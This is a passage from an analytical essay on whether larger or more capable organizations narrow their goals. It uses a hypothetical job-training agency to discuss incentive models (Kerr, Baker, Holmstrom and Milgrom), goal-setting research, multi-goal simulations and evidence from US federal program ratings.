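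Less coherence doesn't necessarily mean less power, either. Sohl-Dickstein suggested thinking of an entity's effective capability as its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. Suppose a small agency has 10 units of capability and applies 80 percent of them toward consistent ends, while a large one has 500 units and applies 30 percent. The large agency is far less coherent, but it applies 150 units toward consistent ends, compared with the small agency's 8.

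Even a perfect measure of coherence would not settle whether capable organizations have broader goals. An agency that consistently weighed lasting work, dignity and local growth would be coherent even though it had three goals. Another agency might aim only to raise its placement rate, but be incoherent because it kept changing its mind about how to do so. Organizations may also become more consistent in some ways as they grow. Gibbons contrasts March, who in effect asked why organizations are less rational than their members, with Simon, who asked why they are more rational. Gibbons thinks both can be true of the same organization.

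### More goals for the agency, fewer for each employee

Suppose the statewide training agency's charter, which once listed three goals, now lists six, and the agency has a department of 150 people for each. It judges each department by its own number: placements within 90 days, counseling sessions completed, new employers signed up, veterans enrolled, clients who finish the addiction program, or course certificates issued. The agency has more official goals than before, but each employee now answers for a single number, whereas when the agency had six caseworkers, each of them dealt with a trainee's whole situation.

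The 58-year-old machinist has been drinking since the plant closed. The addiction department enrolls him and counts him when he finishes. The counseling department counts the sessions he completes. The placement department turns him away because he would probably lower its placement rate. All three departments can meet their targets while he stays out of work, and none is responsible for whether he finds a job.

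Cyert and March expected firms to divide their problems in much this way, with the sales department looking after sales goals and the production department after production goals. The division also affects what people notice. Jonaityte and Warglien cite a 1958 study by DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon, who found that industrial executives saw the aspects of a situation that related to their own department's work.

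Having many goals may be a reason to give each department only one. Hu summarizes computer simulations by Sendil Ethiraj and Daniel Levinthal, in which organizations that pursued several goals at once tended to get stuck with what they were already doing, because a change that helped one goal often hurt another. The simulated organizations did better when they ignored some goals, gave different goals to different units, or took the goals in turn. A manager who follows this advice widens the organization's overall set of goals while narrowing what each department works on, so the first two accounts of capability could both be right about the same agency.

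Execut
ives' pay partly indicates which goals count. Rajan and colleagues found that companies still based it overwhelmingly on financial performance, although bonuses tied to social and environmental objectives had become more common. Firms that announced such goals tended to start programs to pursue them, but the results were unclear, and some firms seemed to announce goals to take pressure off management. In 1992, an internal World Bank review led by Willi Wapenhans criticized a similar problem there, an "approval culture" in which staff focused more on getting loans approved than on how the projects turned out.

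The added goals are still real. If 150 people now work on addiction where nobody did before, the agency has a new operative goal, however crudely it counts the results. Goals face a harder test when they conflict or money runs short. *Structuring the situation* reports very substantial evidence that profitability is a "master switch" in firms, so a shortfall in profit sets off changes across many activities. Greve's insurers, too, pursued size most when they had already met their performance goals. If the agency lost a third of its budget, the departments it closed first would show which goals it had taken on only because it could afford them.

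## The case that rewards and visibility matter more than capability

Suppose the state pays the six-person training agency and the statewide one the same fixed sum for each trainee in work after 90 days. According to the third account of capability and narrowing, caseworkers in both will cut back on counseling about equally, because they face the same reward and outsiders can't easily see what counseling achieves in either agency. In this section, capability means size except where noted. It makes a difference only if it changes what people can observe, what they gain, or what they can do.

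### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

Kerr's 1975 article on rewarding A while hoping for B is the best-known statement of this view. Kerr argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and do those, often neglecting everything else. Employers regularly reward the behavior they say they want to stop.

Kerr's cases come from organizations of very different sizes. An orphanage might have had a staff of 20, while the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam at the peak. Orphanages existed to place children in good homes, but a director's budget, staff and prestige depended on how many children lived there, so the director had a reason to make adoption difficult. American soldiers in the Second World War had a personal reason to win because they could go home once they had won, but in Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, however the war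 was going.

In another case, staff behavior depended on which mistakes managers could see. An insurance company judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when a check was too small but seldom when it was too large, so staff who were unsure about a claim learned to pay it.

Kerr blamed such schemes partly on managers' fascination with objective criteria and their overemphasis on highly visible behavior. He also thought that some managers were hypocritical about what they wanted, and that some cared more about rewarding people fairly than about what works. Hypocrisy has no obvious connection with an organization's size, but the first two causes might be stronger in large organizations, where distant managers see less and have more use for an objective figure. But Kerr did not compare large organizations with small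 ones, and he picked his cases to illustrate a mistake, so they show only that it can happen at any size.

Kerr's "rewards" included much more than bonuses. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) objects that much of the later accounting literature reduced them to incentive pay, and assumed that measuring a behavior and paying for it was enough to produce it.

### Four kinds of agency

People can reward only what they can observe, or think they can. In *Bureaucracy* (1989), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do from day to day and whether they can see what results from it.

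| Kind of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | An office that pays retirement benefits |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army at war |
| Coping | No | No | A public school |

A supervisor at the US Social Security Administration can watch clerks process retirement claims and check that the right amount reaches the right person. Officers in a peacetime army can watch soldiers drill but cannot know whether the drill would win a war. Once fighting starts, commanders can no longer see what small units are doing, but they soon learn whether those units have taken the hill. A school principal sees little of what happens in most classrooms and cannot easily separate the effect of good teaching from the effect of a pupil's home life.

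These agencies tend to go wrong in different ways. Managers in a procedural agency cannot judge people by results, so they judge them by whether they followed the rules. This leads to much the same behavior as Merton described, but he attributed it to strict discipline, while here it happens because results are invisible. In a coping agency, managers are tempted to concentrate on the small part of the work they can count. Wilson thought that even production agencies were at risk, because work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them. By the same reasoning, craft agencies should narrow their goals least, provided the visible result is the one that matters.

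Comparing the army's two rows in the table separates the effect of visibility from that of capability, because the same army, with the same officers and equipment, moves from one kind of organization to another when the fighting starts.

In other cases capability and visibility are harder to separate, because an organization can pay to observe more of its results. The statewide training agency could afford to trace its trainees after two years, which might turn counseling from coping work into something closer to craft, but the six-person agency probably could not. Even with more money, results can remain unclear. Krause (2025), in *Obtaining Comparable Measures of Organizational Performance*, notes that much public work is hard to connect to changes in outcomes, and that events beyond an agency's control can make it look as if it is performing badly. For example, if a factory that employs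 many trainees closes in the second year, a follow-up survey will make good counseling look ineffective.

*Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, a study of political appointees in US agencies, notes that researchers often rely on Wilson's typology although nobody had systematically measured its two dimensions at any level of government. Placing an agency in the table is therefore a matter of judgment.

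People whose results are invisible don't always fall back on numbers. In a review of Wilson's book, the blogger davekasten stresses Wilson's view that agencies with nothing like profit to guide them develop a strong culture and sense of mission. This can lead an agency to resist a new job that conflicts with its existing work, even if the job would bring it more power. If Wilson was right, a shared mission can protect unmeasured work and limit the buildup of goals that the second account predicts.

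### A model in which capability cancels out

A model by the economist George Baker helps to show what would have to be true for capability to matter. It comes from Baker's 2002 article *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. In the version below, the training agency divides its effort among several tasks, and *e* is the list of how much effort goes into each. A unit of effort on a task adds something to what the state really values, and the list *f* gives these amounts. It also adds something to the state's measure, and the list *g* gives those. Then:

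- the value of the work is f·e, which means multiplying each task's effort by its entry in *f* and adding up the results;
- the measure is g·e, calculated in the same way;
- the effort costs the agency |e|²/(2k), where |e|² is the sum of the squared efforts;
- the state pays the agency *b* for each unit of the measure.

The number *k* stands for capability. An agency with a higher *k* can do more of every kind of work for the same cost. Baker's model has no *k*. It is added here for this comparison, so the conclusions about capability below are not Baker's.

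The agency chooses the effort *e* that maximizes its payment minus its cost, b(g·e) − |e|²/(2k), which gives e = kbg. A more capable agency, one with a higher *k*, does more work but still divides it among the tasks in the proportions given by *g*.

The state can predict this, so it picks the *b* that makes value minus cost largest. With e = kbg, value minus cost comes to kb(f·g) − kb²|g|²/2, which peaks at b = f·g/|g|². The net value is then k(f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the state could simply order the ideal effort, it would order e = kf, for a net value of k|f|²/2. Dividing the first of these by the second gives the share of attainable value that the state gets:

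(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ

Here θ is the angle between *f* and *g*, so it is zero when the measure weights every task in proportion to its value. The share of value lost is 1 − cos²θ, which does not depend on *k*. Baker used the cosine as an index of how well a measure fits its purpose. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it, which gives the share of value kept when nobody worries about risk.

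Suppose the agency's two tasks are placing trainees quickly and counseling them, both equally valuable, so f = (1,1). The state measures only placement, so g = (1,0). The best *b* is 1, and the agency puts *k* units of effort into placement and none into counseling. That produces a value of *k* at a cost of *k*/2, for a net value of *k*/2. With *k* units of effort on each task, the value would be 2*k* and the cost *k*, for a net value of *k*. The agency therefore loses half the attainable net value at every level of capability. But an agency with a *k* of 10 loses ten times as much as one with a *k* of 1, so a funder might still have more reason to worry about the more capable one.

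### Actions that raise only the measure

The result changes if the agency can raise the measure without doing anything useful. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave students the answers to a statewide test in 1989 to improve her performance rating. A training agency might similarly pay a friendly employer to keep trainees on the payroll until day 91.

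If we add this trick as a third action, f = (1,1,0) and g = (1,0,1), and the best *b* falls to one half. The agency puts k/2 of effort into real placement and k/2 into the trick, and still does no counseling. The value is k/2 and the cost is k/4, which leaves a net value of k/4, so three quarters of the attainable value is now lost. The measure is still *k*, so the placement figures would not show that the value of the work had halved. If the state had kept *b* at 1, the agency would have produced a value of *k* at a cost of *k*, for a net value of zero.

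Capability matters here if it makes such actions possible. A statewide agency has lawyers, statisticians and contracts with hundreds of employers, and could probably find tricks that six caseworkers would never think of or could not carry out. This is the most plausible way that capability could still cause narrowing, as the first account claims, even though *k* cancels.

Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on contracts, describes a similar case in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). Holmström's first job after university was as a planner at Ahlstrom, which was one of the ten largest companies in Finland and took pride in keeping up with advances in management. The company had built a mathematical model with thousands of variables to help top managers divide investment money among its factories. People at the factories wanted to know which numbers to feed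 into it so that their own plans would get funding. Holmström came to doubt the data and recommended abandoning the project. The company's management capacity had created new numbers to manipulate, but the investment money gave people a reason to manipulate them.

A more capable organization may also be able to do useful work that nobody measures. If the large agency could run a mentoring program as valuable per unit of effort as its other two tasks, but the state still paid only for placements, then f = (1,1,1), g = (1,0,0), and the agency would lose two thirds of the attainable value. It would produce no less than before, but it would fall further short of what it could do.

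Better measurement, however, can cut the loss sharply. Suppose a two-year survey picks up only half the effect of counseling, so that g = (1,½). The share lost then drops from a half to a tenth. A more accurate count of placements would not reduce the loss, because it would leave the angle between *f* and *g* unchanged.

Greater accuracy does help with a separate problem. Baker's full model includes luck, and people who dislike having their pay depend on it. If *r* stands for how much they dislike risk and σ² for how much luck affects the measure, then with *k* added as before the share of value kept becomes:

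cos²θ × k|g|² / (k|g|² + rσ²)

The second part rises toward 1 as *k* grows, so capability reduces the loss from luck but not the loss from measuring the wrong thing. The best *b* also rises with *k*, so a funder would rely more heavily on the same flawed measure when dealing with a more capable agency. The first account predicts this too, but in the model the agency divides its effort exactly as before.

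The cancellation depends on the strong assumptions that payment rises in a straight line with the measure, that nobody does anything without payment, and that the tasks are equally demanding and independent of one another. Budde demonstrated how much independence matters with a case in which each task makes the other easier. In that case, the agency with two tasks would lose a quarter of the attainable value instead of half, and multiplying its capability by ten would not change that share. The loss is smaller because caseworkers paid only for placements would still do some counseling to help with them.

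Growth might make narrowing worse, however, because larger organizations tend to divide labor more. In the six-person agency, a caseworker who counsels the machinist learns which employers would suit him. If the statewide agency gives counseling and placement to different departments, most of that benefit disappears, and the share lost could rise from a quarter toward a half even if the measure stays the same. This is only an inference from the model.

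People can also face incentives that aren't in their contracts. Baker offered the model to explain the decay that Goodhart's law describes, and gave the example of schools, where paying teachers for high test scores would encourage teaching to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, add that teachers may have this incentive even without a bonus, because high scores suggest talent and can lead to later raises. They also find that if such career hopes already draw people toward the wrong tasks, a distorted measure can be better than an undistorted one, because it can offset that effect.

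### Why weak rewards can be best

In Baker's model, the agency would do nothing at all if *b* were zero, so it is worth paying for any measure that has some positive connection with value. Holmstrom and Milgrom started from a different view of work and concluded that it can be best to pay no bonus, even for something an employer can measure well. Their basic argument relies on four assumptions:

- People like working up to a point, so they will put in some hours for a fixed wage.
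- Within those hours, they don't mind how they divide their time, and will follow the employer's wishes.
- All tasks draw on the same limited attention, so an hour on one makes an hour on any other more burdensome.
- One task leaves nothing that anyone can measure, and the job is worthless if the worker ignores it completely.

Suppose a caseworker will happily work 35 hours a week on a fixed salary, and the director asks her to spend 20 on placement and 15 on counseling. She has no reason to refuse. Then the director offers a bonus for each placement. An hour of placement now pays more than an hour of counseling and is no more tiring, so she moves all her time to placement. She may work 40 hours instead of 35, but by the fourth assumption, her work is now worth nothing. In the model this happens however small the bonus is, so the director should pay none.

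Holmstrom and Milgrom used this result to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely include payments for finishing on time, although delays are common and infuriating. Homeowners also want courtesy and attention to detail, which they cannot easily specify. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include such payments. They attribute this to the work being more standardized, with quality that buyers can monitor. They admit another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and so make any deadline meaningless.

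The tasks may not compete so completely. Suppose an extra hour of placement is worth $10 to the state, and an hour of counseling is worth $8. If each hour of placement displaces half an hour of counseling, the best reward for an hour of placement is $10 minus $4, or $6. If it displaces a full hour, the best reward is only $2. Both figures would be lower if they accounted for luck. If counseling makes placement easier instead, the best reward is higher than $10. So a strong reward can be best for a measure in one job and a weak reward best for the same measure in another, depending on what else the worker has to do.

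For the same reason, better measurement would reduce the loss mainly if it covered the task that now goes unmeasured. The director would gain little by counting placements more precisely, but if she could measure counseling reasonably well, she could reward both tasks and would not have to choose between strong incentives and balanced work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss evidence that indirectly compares the roles of measurement and size. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied why electronics firms employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent representatives in others. The best predictor was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales. Many of the firms used both arrangements, which suggested to Holmstrom and Milgrom that scale played a lesser role. However, the study does not show whether salespeople neglected other work. Field studies of what people stop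 doing when organizations set targets test this more directly.

An organization's size still matters somewhat in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought that paying people by the piece might be especially harmful in large hierarchies, where it is hard to tell what each person contributes to a team. If managers know this, large organizations should pay smaller bonuses and might narrow their goals less.

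Large organizations also have more freedom to divide jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to some workers and the rest to others, even if all are equally able. The employer can then offer the first group large bonuses, because they have no unmeasured work to neglect. An agency with 900 caseworkers can do this more easily than one with six, if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that they often cannot, since someone paid for speed can always skimp on quality. The machinist whom three departments dealt with separately suffered from this kind of division.

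Holmstrom and Milgrom also explain bureaucratic rules differently from Merton. When an employer cannot measure someone's main work well enough to reward it, the employer can instead encourage it by forbidding alternatives, such as personal telephone calls or selling another firm's products. On this account, rigid rules are a sensible response to poor measurement, and a small office with hard-to-measure work would need them as much as a large one.

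Economists have also derived responses other than weak bonuses from these models. In *Misaligned Agents*, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026) model a manager whose single decision is how to divide resources between two aims, so the employer cannot split the job between two people. They find that when one aim is much harder to measure, the employer should hire someone who cares about that aim more than the employer does, and then pay strong bonuses for the other. The manager's preferences keep the bonuses from drawing too many resources toward the measured aim. If the measures are useless, or capture everything, the employer does better with a manager who shares the employer's preferences.

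This result is theoretical, but it affects how we should read the evidence on narrowing. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that a firm that takes its broad stated goals seriously could still pay narrow bonuses. Many observers have treated this gap between goals and bonuses as a sign of window dressing or mission drift. But a training agency that paid bonuses only for placements, for example, might have chosen office managers who care unusually deeply about counseling. In the model, such managers can also earn the most, partly because employers compete for them, so a well-funded agency could afford this protection against narrowing more easily than a poor one.

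## The case that narrow goals come first and make organizations capable

Suppose two training agencies open in neighboring towns in the same year, each with six caseworkers. One tries to provide lasting work, dignity and local growth. The other concentrates on placing people in jobs, and leaves local growth to the town council and dignity to the churches. Ten years later the first still has six caseworkers and the second has 900. The second agency's goals were just as narrow when it opened, but a researcher who compared the two agencies only after those ten years might conclude that growth had narrowed its goals.

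According to this fourth account, organizations that choose a few clear goals do better, and so attract money, staff and clients. Capability here means size and resources, because success tends to bring those. If the account is right, a link between capability and narrow goals need not be a sign of failure. Nobody at the large agency has abandoned a purpose, although some trainees may need help that no one in town now offers.

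### Jensen's argument for a single score

Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that it is logically impossible to maximize in more than one dimension unless the measures always rise and fall together. A manager told to maximize current profit, market share and future growth has no principled way to choose when they conflict. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, quote Jensen's prediction that "confusion and a lack of purpose" would handicap such a firm against its competitors. If Jensen is right, firms with a single objective should tend to outlast firms with several.

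The training agency's director might face this problem when choosing between two plans. One would place 120 people in jobs and restore the confidence of 20. The other would place 100 and restore the confidence of 50. If she is told only to maximize both results, she can't choose, because each plan does better on one of them. If the board counts both results equally, the second plan wins by 150 points to 140. If it counts restored confidence as half a placement, the first wins by 130 to 125.

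So Jensen's logic requires a single score, but that score can cover several purposes if someone sets the trade-offs between them. For companies, Jensen argued that the score should be the firm's total long-run market value. He argued that maximizing it also makes society best off if there are no monopolies and no externalities (costs or benefits to outsiders). A public training agency has no market value, so only his argument for a single score applies to it.

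Jensen argued against stakeholder theory, which holds that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the firm, including employees, customers and neighbors. He objected that its supporters would not say how to trade off these interests, so nobody could hold managers to account. Stakeholder theorists, the best known of whom is the philosopher R. Edward Freeman, reply that a manager's main task is to find decisions that serve several groups at once, and that trade-offs are a last resort. They add that long-run value gives little practical guidance, because nobody can calculate how most decisions will affect it.

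Ethiraj and Levinthal similarly argue that firms set intermediate targets to guide employees. A salesperson deciding whether to telephone a stranger cannot work out the effect on the firm's future cash flow, so the firm sets a target such as a number of calls. Even a firm with one overall objective therefore ends up with many goals at lower levels. They also quote the management scholar Marshall Meyer, who reported in 2002 that firms commonly had 50 to 60 top-level measures. The survival of so many firms with dozens of measures suggests that having several goals is less crippling than Jensen thought.

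### A simulation of organizations with many goals

The simulations by Ethiraj and Levinthal that Hu summarized show how having many goals can leave an organization stuck. The simplest version works as follows:

1. An organization faces 24 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to open in the evenings.
2. Every decision affects every goal. For each goal, the computer gives "yes" and "no" separate random values between 0 and 1, so an option that is good for one goal may be bad for another.
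3. The score on a goal is the average value of the 24 current choices, and overall performance is the average score across all the goals.
4. In each period, managers try reversing one randomly chosen decision. They keep the change only if it makes no goal worse.

Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated organizations over 250 periods and averaged the results of 250 runs. The organizations' performance started at about 0.5. It rose to about 0.66 for those with one goal and about 0.58 for those with two, but did not improve for those with eight.

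A short calculation, which is not in their article, explains these figures. With one goal, managers eventually settle every decision on the better of two random values, which averages 2/3. With *G* goals, the chance that one option is better for all of them is 1/2^(G−1). Managers can improve only those decisions, and the rest stay at an average of 1/2. The expected final score is therefore:

1/2 + 1/(3 × 2^G)

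This gives 0.67 for one goal, 0.58 for two and 0.501 for eight. With eight goals, only one decision in 128 has an option that is better for every goal, and managers in about nine out of ten organizations cannot make any acceptable change.

In a more complex version, the value of each choice also depends on an average of five other decisions. Opening in the evening, for instance, may help only if the agency also hires evening counselors. Organizations with fewer than eight goals did slightly better in this version, because the interactions sometimes moved them out of mediocre arrangements. Organizations with eight goals still got stuck, even when managers could change a quarter of all decisions at once every 25 periods.

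As Hu noted, three remedies helped: pursuing one goal throughout, taking the goals in turn, and giving each department its own goal. The same kind of calculation shows which goals benefit. The table gives expected scores for an organization with four unrelated goals, four departments, no interactions between decisions, and enough time for managers to try every change.

| What managers pursue | Score on each goal | Average |
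|---|---|---|
| All four goals at once | 0.52 on each | 0.52 |
| One goal throughout | 0.67 on that goal, 0.50 on the others | 0.54 |
| One goal at a time | 0.67 on the latest goal, 0.50 on the others | 0.54 |
| A different goal in each department | 0.54 on each | 0.54 |

The three remedies have the same average but spread the gains differently. When managers pursue one goal throughout, the whole gain comes from that goal. The other goals stay at 0.50 on average, so in any one organization about half of them end up worse than they began. When managers take goals in turn, work on each new goal undoes the progress on the last.

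Ethiraj and Levinthal found that when decisions interacted, the three remedies worked about equally well for four goals, but dividing the goals among departments worked best for eight. That advantage shrank when the departments' decisions depended heavily on one another. Changing goals caused a sharp drop in overall performance, and changing them quickly left too little time to improve on any of them.

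Their real example of taking goals in turn is Komatsu, a Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Its head, Ryoichi Kawai, pursued quality in the early 1960s, then lower costs, then expansion abroad, then lower costs again, and in the early 1980s a wider range of products. Komatsu presumably kept some of its gains in quality when it turned to costs, although the table would predict that it lost them all. Real managers can protect earlier gains while they pursue a new goal, which the simulated managers cannot do because they ignore each goal as soon as they drop it.

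Whether goals support one another or conflict matters most for the goals left out. In the simulation, when goals tended to support one another, concentrating on one worked best because the others improved along with it. When they tended to conflict, concentrating on one damaged the rest, and pursuing them in turn worked better. The training agency's goals probably conflict, since placement and counseling compete for the same hours. The simulation may understate the harm to counseling because the simulated managers never run out of time or money.

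Ethiraj and Levinthal acknowledge that their results depend on the assumption that managers cannot combine goals into one score. If managers could do that, as Jensen recommended, having many goals would cause no special difficulty. Ethiraj and Levinthal support the assumption with a good deal of psychological research, including evidence that people struggle even to add up different categories of their own spending.

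But rejecting every change that worsens the result on any goal is extreme. If managers need only an acceptable result on each goal, as Cyert and March thought, they can accept a slightly worse result on one. Spare resources make this easier, so a rich organization might be less likely to freeze than a poor one, and have less need to narrow its goals.

### The dispute over goal setting

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham led the research mentioned earlier, which found that specific, challenging goals raise people's performance. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people such a target and tell others only to do their best. A target directs people's attention, and the gap between it and their current output makes them work harder and persist longer. According to Locke and Latham, people must be committed to the goal, able to reach it, and free of conflicting goals. A caseworker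 who has to produce both quick placements and restored confidence has conflicting goals.

This research supports part of the fourth account, but a person solving more anagrams is quite different from an organization growing. The research also concerns how specific a goal is rather than how many goals there are, and an organization can have 50 specific goals.

In *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues argued that scholars had oversold goal setting and largely ignored its side effects. The side effects they listed included neglect of work outside the goal, riskier choices, dishonesty, damage to an organization's culture, and less interest in the work for its own sake. They also thought targets could hinder learning and cooperation.

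In one of the experiments they cite, Barry Staw and Richard Boettger asked students to correct a paragraph supposedly meant for a business school brochure. The paragraph had grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. Students told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students given an explicit goal of correcting one kind.

Two company cases are a problem for the idea that narrow goals build capability. In the late 1960s, Ford set a tight schedule for producing a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. It met those goals with the Pinto, but managers had signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed, and the car could catch fire when another vehicle hit it. Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. A researcher who judged either company by its targets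 would have thought it was doing well.

Ordóñez and colleagues advise managers to set comprehensive goals that cover, for example, both quality and quantity. But they report that people with several goals tend to concentrate on one. In a stock-picking experiment, participants with difficult targets for both quality and quantity sacrificed quality. Adding goals can therefore fail to protect the neglected work, and if Ethiraj and Levinthal are right, it can also stop improvement.

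Locke and Latham (2009), in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?*, accused their critics of treating anecdotes as evidence. They questioned whether an experiment that linked targets with cheating was typical, and pointed out that they had been among the first to warn practitioners about the dangers of goals. Latham had given such a warning in Seijts and Latham (2005), *Learning versus performance goals*, which argued that targets for results can harm performance when people first need to acquire knowledge or skills. It recommended setting a goal for what to learn instead. Although both sides agreed that goals can do harm, the 2009 reply was harsh. CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* quotes it advising the critics to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind".

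In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, the critics Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) agreed that the cheating finding was not typical, but explained that most goal-setting experiments give people no opportunity to cheat, take unhealthy risks or neglect anything that matters. So the lack of such findings is poor evidence that the harm is rare. The critics also denied relying on anecdotes alone, and cited experiments on dishonesty, risk taking and narrowed attention.

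Latham and Locke published a further response, *Science and Ethics*, in the same issue. By then the two sides agreed that specific goals concentrate effort on whatever the goal specifies, but disagreed about how often the neglect and dishonesty outweigh the gain. Researchers cannot settle that disagreement with experiments that record only one outcome.

### Which came first?

The first and fourth accounts both predict that large organizations will have narrower goals than small ones, but they differ on which comes first. If capability causes narrowing, an organization should grow before its goals narrow. If narrow goals produce capability, its goals should narrow before it grows, or be narrow from the start. Researchers need to follow the same organizations for years to distinguish the two accounts, because a comparison at a single moment cannot show the order of events. For example, a finding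 that US federal agencies with clearer goals perform better would fit both.

Ethiraj and Levinthal cite the business historian Alfred Chandler, who argued that companies could grow much larger once they split into divisions that pursued their own goals. This looks like goals narrowing, at least within each division, before the company grows. But DuPont, one of Chandler's main examples, had already grown and entered new industries before it adopted divisions in 1921.

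General Motors was large long before it adopted the narrow goal that Ordóñez and colleagues describe. In 2002 it had 28.2 percent of the US market for cars and light trucks, and its executives set a target of 29 percent and wore pins with the number on them. The company offered more interest-free loans and deals with no money down, and lost money on each vehicle. By 2009 it was bankrupt. This order of events fits the first account better than the fourth, although a long decline in market share may have prompted the target. In that case, the company adopted the target because it was weak, not because it was large.

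An organization can narrow its goals before it grows without the narrowing causing the growth. Suppose the state offers the training agency a large contract that pays only for placements. The director drops counseling in March to qualify and hires 200 people in September. The contract caused both changes, as the third account would predict. Studying only the agencies that survive can also mislead. If ten agencies specialize and seven choose badly and close, a researcher who studies the remaining three will overestimate how much specializing helps.

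Changes imposed from outside would make a better test. A legislature might merge several training agencies to save on rent, for reasons unrelated to their goals. If the merged agency then dropped counseling while similar agencies kept it, that would support the first account. Or a court might remove one function from some agencies without changing their budgets. If those agencies later outgrew the others, with no change in how their funders paid them, that would support the fourth account. Both accounts could be true, since success at a narrow goal can fund growth, and growth can give managers more reason to rely on the measure that brought it.

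## Whether larger and better-managed organizations have narrower goals

Most studies that compare organizations by capability use data from a single point in time. Such data can show whether more capable organizations have narrower goals, but not whether growth or narrowing came first. The answer depends on the study's definitions of capability and narrowing.

### Large federal programs have more measurable goals

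In the 2000s, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) graded federal programs with a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool. Each program also listed between one and 38 performance objectives. Jung's *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies* (2009) used these records to compare 767 programs. Capability here means the size of a program's budget and its management and planning capacity, which Jung took from OMB's grades.

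Jung calculated the share of each program's objectives that had no concrete target. For example, an objective to process states' grant applications in an average of 30 days had a target, but one about the number of full-time students at Howard University had none for 2007. Jung also calculated the share of each program's measures that counted outputs, such as people trained, rather than outcomes, such as people who found work. On average, 31 percent of a program's objectives had no concrete target, and 48 percent of its measures counted outputs.

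Jung found that large programs had less vague goals than small ones, having expected the opposite. The table gives the differences in percentage points, after allowing for the type of program, the agency that ran it and several other characteristics. Small programs had budgets under $65 million, and large ones had over $400 million.

| Comparison | Objectives without a concrete target | Measures that count outputs |
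|---|---|---|
| Large program instead of small | 7.5 lower | 5.7 lower |
| Medium program instead of small | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Management grade 10 points higher | 3.9 lower | No clear difference |
| Planning grade 10 points higher | 2.5 lower | 2.1 lower |

Jung describes the gaps between large and small programs as about 0.10 percent, but that figure is a standardized coefficient, and the gaps in the original units are much bigger. Jung's standard errors imply that the gap in missing targets could be anywhere from about 2 to 13 points, and the gap in output measures from almost nothing to about 11.

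Jung suggested that programs with more money can hire and train better people to set goals. For example, the training agency with 900 caseworkers could pay a statistician to work out a realistic placement target, while the agency with six might leave the target blank.

So programs with more money put more of their goals in measurable form. An organization can do this without giving up any of its aims, and Jung did not count programs' purposes or examine how their staff spent their time. The lower share of output measures doesn't rule out narrowing either. Outcomes are closer to what a program is for, but an outcome measure can still leave out a lot. One of Jung's examples is the share of people who get a job within a year of finishing a training program. By that standard, the state's 90-day placement rate is also an outcome measure, even with its omissions.

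### When the grade already includes the goal

Jung's results for management and planning capacity are weaker evidence than the result for budget size, because programs could earn a better grade by having measurable goals. Planning capacity was the average of two OMB grades, one for a program's design and one for its strategic planning. To grade strategic planning, examiners asked whether the program had "a limited number of specific long-term performance measures" that focused on outcomes, and whether those measures had ambitious targets. They asked similar questions about its annual measures.

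Suppose two training programs have equally good managers. One promises to raise its placement rate from 60 to 70 percent in three years, and the other promises to help people regain their dignity. The examiners would give the first program the higher planning grade. If a researcher then found that programs with high planning grades had more targets, part of the reason would be that the examiners gave higher grades to programs with targets.

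The overlap is less direct for management capacity, which Jung measured by averaging the grades for management and results. Still, examiners asked whether managers regularly collected performance information and whether the program had met its annual and long-term goals, which a program can hardly show without targets. Jung took the grades from 2006 and the objectives from 2007, but this helps little because, as Jung acknowledged, many programs got the same grades in both years.

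OMB Watch, a nonprofit that monitored the grading process, doubted that examiners were looking at the right kinds of outcomes. The political scientist David Lewis concluded that the grades reflected real differences in performance, even though standards were uneven and examiners varied in expertise. But even perfectly accurate grades would partly reflect the goals they were supposed to explain.

Budget size has no such overlap, because it comes from the accounts rather than the examiners' questions. But program managers wrote their objectives for the office that helps draw up the president's budget, and a manager with $900 million at stake may have taken more care to write what the examiners wanted. Perrow's warning about official goals applies to these objectives too.

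Researchers can avoid the overlap by measuring management capacity from other records. Lee (2006), in *The Political Environment of Public Organizations*, studied 115 federal agencies and measured capacity as the share of employees whose jobs the government classed as management and program analysis. Agencies with a larger share of these staff relied less on subjective indicators and counts of workload, and more on objective indicators of results. The association was modest. An agency one standard deviation above average in its share of these staff scored a little under a fifth of a standard deviation lower on Lee's measure of reliance on subjective or workload indicators.

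Agencies with more management capacity had goals that were more measurable, but they did not have fewer goals. Lee suggested that management analysts can help an agency define its long-term aims, but that the number of aims is often beyond the agency's control. Lee measured management capacity by counting these analysts, whom agencies hire partly to plan programs and objectives, so it is not surprising that agencies with more of them had better indicators. This count may reveal little about whether an agency was well run in other ways.

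### Why a large agency differs from a large program

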